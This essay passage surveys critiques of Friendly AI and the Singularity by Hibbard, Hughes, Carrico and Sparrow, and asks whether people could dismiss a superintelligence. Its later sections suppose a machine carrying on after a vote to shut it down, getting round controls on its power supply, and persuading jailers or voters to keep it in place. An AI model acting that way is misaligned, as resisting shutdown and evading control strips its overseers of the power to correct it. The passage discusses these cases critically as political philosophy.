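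He answered the objection that officials would be too stupid by saying that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove their machines safe. He argued that having to hide its computers and staff would slow a group that refused to cooperate, while the government could fund a safe project from a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion. He called countries that refused to regulate a "disturbing problem", and could only hope that the world would become more democratic and cooperative in time.

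Hibbard was right that rich companies would own the machines. In 2026 they own the leading models, several of which are closely matched, and progress has so far been gradual enough for governments to notice. Yudkowsky was right that officials cannot inspect a design and see what the AI will do, since even the companies cannot do this reliably. His weakest claim was that anyone skilled enough to control a superintelligence would be too decent to abuse it. Brilliant engineers have worked for dreadful governments, and some believed in the cause.

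He seems to have become less sure of it. In 2004 he asked whether careful AI projects that did not want to rule the world would still have anything to fight over, and answered, "I honestly don't know." The treaty he now favours would require far more government control than Hibbard asked for in 2003.

Hibbard also doubted that the institute would be allowed to finish. In 1977 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device, and the US government threatened him with prison if he publicised it. Hibbard expected the Defense Department to take over any small group that came close to true AI. In that case, the institute's intention to count everyone equally would have mattered only if the Defense Department shared it.

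### "Millennial apocalyptic"

Other critics objected to how Singularity believers imagined the future. In an essay on the politics of transhumanism circulated in January 2002, the sociologist James Hughes wrote that most Extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic which they call 'the Singularity'". He compared it to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to lift believers into heaven. He thought that it appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and that it would elevate a technical elite while probably wiping out everyone else.

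Yudkowsky replied on 6 January that Hughes had to deal with the technical arguments before he could explain the belief as religious feeling. He noted that centuries of stories about winged angels did not stop the Wright brothers from flying. On collective action, he asked, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He also objected that wiping out everyone else was the opposite of what the institute wanted.

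Hughes answered that he had meant a sociological observation, not an insult, and that he felt some millennial longing himself. He now placed Yudkowsky among those who think people must work to bring about a better world, rather than those who wait for the chosen few to be saved. Yudkowsky still disliked the label. He described human politics as "a temporary means to a transhuman end" and said a vision could hardly be more apolitical.

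By March, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) had added that belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among such movements, but it kept the comparison with the Rapture and the claim about collective action. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about evidence, since a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. But the project was political even though it was called apolitical, because a small group makes a large political decision when it plans to build the most powerful thing in the world and consult everyone's extrapolated wishes only afterwards.

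Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, argued in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) that futurists had turned the attributes of God into engineering goals, with superintelligence in place of omniscience. On his blog, Amor Mundi, he complained that they substituted an ideal outcome, which they hoped to "implement unilaterally", for an open future that many people shape by arguing with each other. He quoted the physicist Richard Jones, who worried that transhumanists had "just one fixed vision", not that they had let their imaginations run wild.

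Carrico came close to the objection that Friendly AI takes one good outcome for granted, but his point was about politics rather than computer science. In a discussion under Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he wrote that ideologies begin by recognising that people want different things and then dream of combining those wants into "a singular vision". He thought such attempts were bound to fail and had a bloody history. In April 2008 he added that talk of existential risk too easily becomes an excuse for getting round democratic politics, though he did not deny that some risks are real (Amor Mundi, 2008).

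Carrico's criticism fits some of what Yudkowsky wrote poorly. The 2004 proposal was supposed to leave the future open and to abolish itself if people did not want it. The word "unilaterally" is fair, however, since a few programmers would start the process. An Amor Mundi reader signing as "Utilitarian" made much the same reply Yudkowsky made to Hughes. He wrote that any movement can easily be compared to a religion, so critics still have to examine the substance. If a superintelligence is coming, people need some plan for it, and Carrico's preference for open argument leaves open what the machine should do.

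### Kind masters

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence was coming and that its makers could keep it benevolent, but he argued that it would still be a disaster. He began with Minsky's 1970 remark about what might happen once computers had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

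Sparrow relied on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On the more familiar view, you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want. Republican theorists say that this isn't enough. A slave whose kind master never interferes can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. He has to watch the master's mood and hope that it lasts. Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he ever does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as they judge them.

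Laws also interfere with people, but Pettit thinks they need not dominate anyone. In a well-run democracy, citizens can challenge a law in public, and officials must give reasons that the citizens accept. If officials fail to do so, citizens can check the government's power and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

Put as an argument, Sparrow's case runs as follows:

1. People are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, however kindly that power is used.
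2. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. It could therefore interfere arbitrarily, and only its own goodwill would stop it.
4. So people who lived under a Friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

Unlike Leitl's complaint that absolute enforcement is evil, Sparrow's argument applies even to a machine that enforces nothing. It also holds even if the machine is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, since it still could if it did want to. Sparrow thought people would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made such a desire impossible. He doubted that anyone could impose this on a superintelligence, and noted that fixing its desires for ever would make any mistake in them permanent.

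The first premise is the most doubtful. A woman's neighbours could lock her up if they all agreed to, and only their goodwill and habits prevent it. If the bare capacity to interfere made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free. A republican can answer that the neighbours are not a single agent, and that any of them who tried it would face resistance from the rest. That difference makes a lone superintelligence more worrying than several that restrain each other. But their mutual restraint may not help much if nobody restrains them on behalf of people.

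Yudkowsky's comparison of a Sysop with the laws of physics suggests another reply, that a superintelligence unable to make choices would not be anyone's master. Gravity has complete power over people, but it is not their master because it makes no choices. This reply does not apply to a machine that interprets people's wishes and decides what they would have wanted, because such a machine makes choices all the time.

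### A machine that people could dismiss

Pettit's theory suggests testing any powerful machine by whether the people under it can get rid of it. Extrapolated volition has what Yudkowsky called an "escape hatch". The machine replaces itself or shuts down if people's extrapolated wishes are against having it. But this depends on what people would want, while Pettit's condition concerns their own judgement. Even if every person on Earth voted to dismiss the machine, it might carry on because it had worked out that they would vote differently if they were wiser.

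Yudkowsky expected people to decide by direct vote once they knew enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then the machine would decide whether they were ready, as a guardian does for a child. The off switch and the Last Judge don't change this, because they work only before the programmers set the AI "irrevocably in motion".

A superintelligence could instead run the courts, hospitals and power grid while people kept the power to dismiss it by majority vote at any time. It would explain its decisions in public and, if it lost a vote, hand everything over and shut down. Sparrow allows that a government with such checks can leave its citizens free, so it is hard to see why this machine would dominate them. People might even be freer under a rather selfish machine they could dismiss than under a saintly one they could not.

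A vote to dismiss the machine would be hard to enforce. If the machine leaves only because it chooses to respect the vote, people still depend on its goodwill. They need some power over it that it cannot remove, such as control of its electricity, but according to Sparrow's second premise, a superintelligence would find a way around any such control. It might not even need to resist, since a machine as persuasive as Vinge's imaginary prisoner, who could talk his slow-witted jailers into freeing him, could presumably win every election.

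People must also be able to live without the machine. If it had grown the food and treated the sick for fifty years, few people might remember how, and voters who would starve if they dismissed it have no real choice. If it was also their only defence against hostile AIs, dismissing it could be fatal. A majority vote also doesn't protect the minority, who would need courts and rights that the machine could not override.

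These conditions are easier to meet with a moderately powerful machine, or with several machines that do different jobs and could replace one another. They are hardest to meet with the single unrivalled superintelligence that Yudkowsky expected by default, so Sparrow's argument is strongest against the kind of machine that Friendly AI was meant to make safe.

He concluded that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all, and suggested treating it as the world treats research on chemical and biological weapons. He allowed that people might sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets. If somebody else was about to release a hostile superintelligence, for instance, a kind master would be better than death. A ban would itself need an authority with power over everyone who owns a large computer, but that authority would consist of human beings,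 whom other people can vote out, prosecute or disobey.
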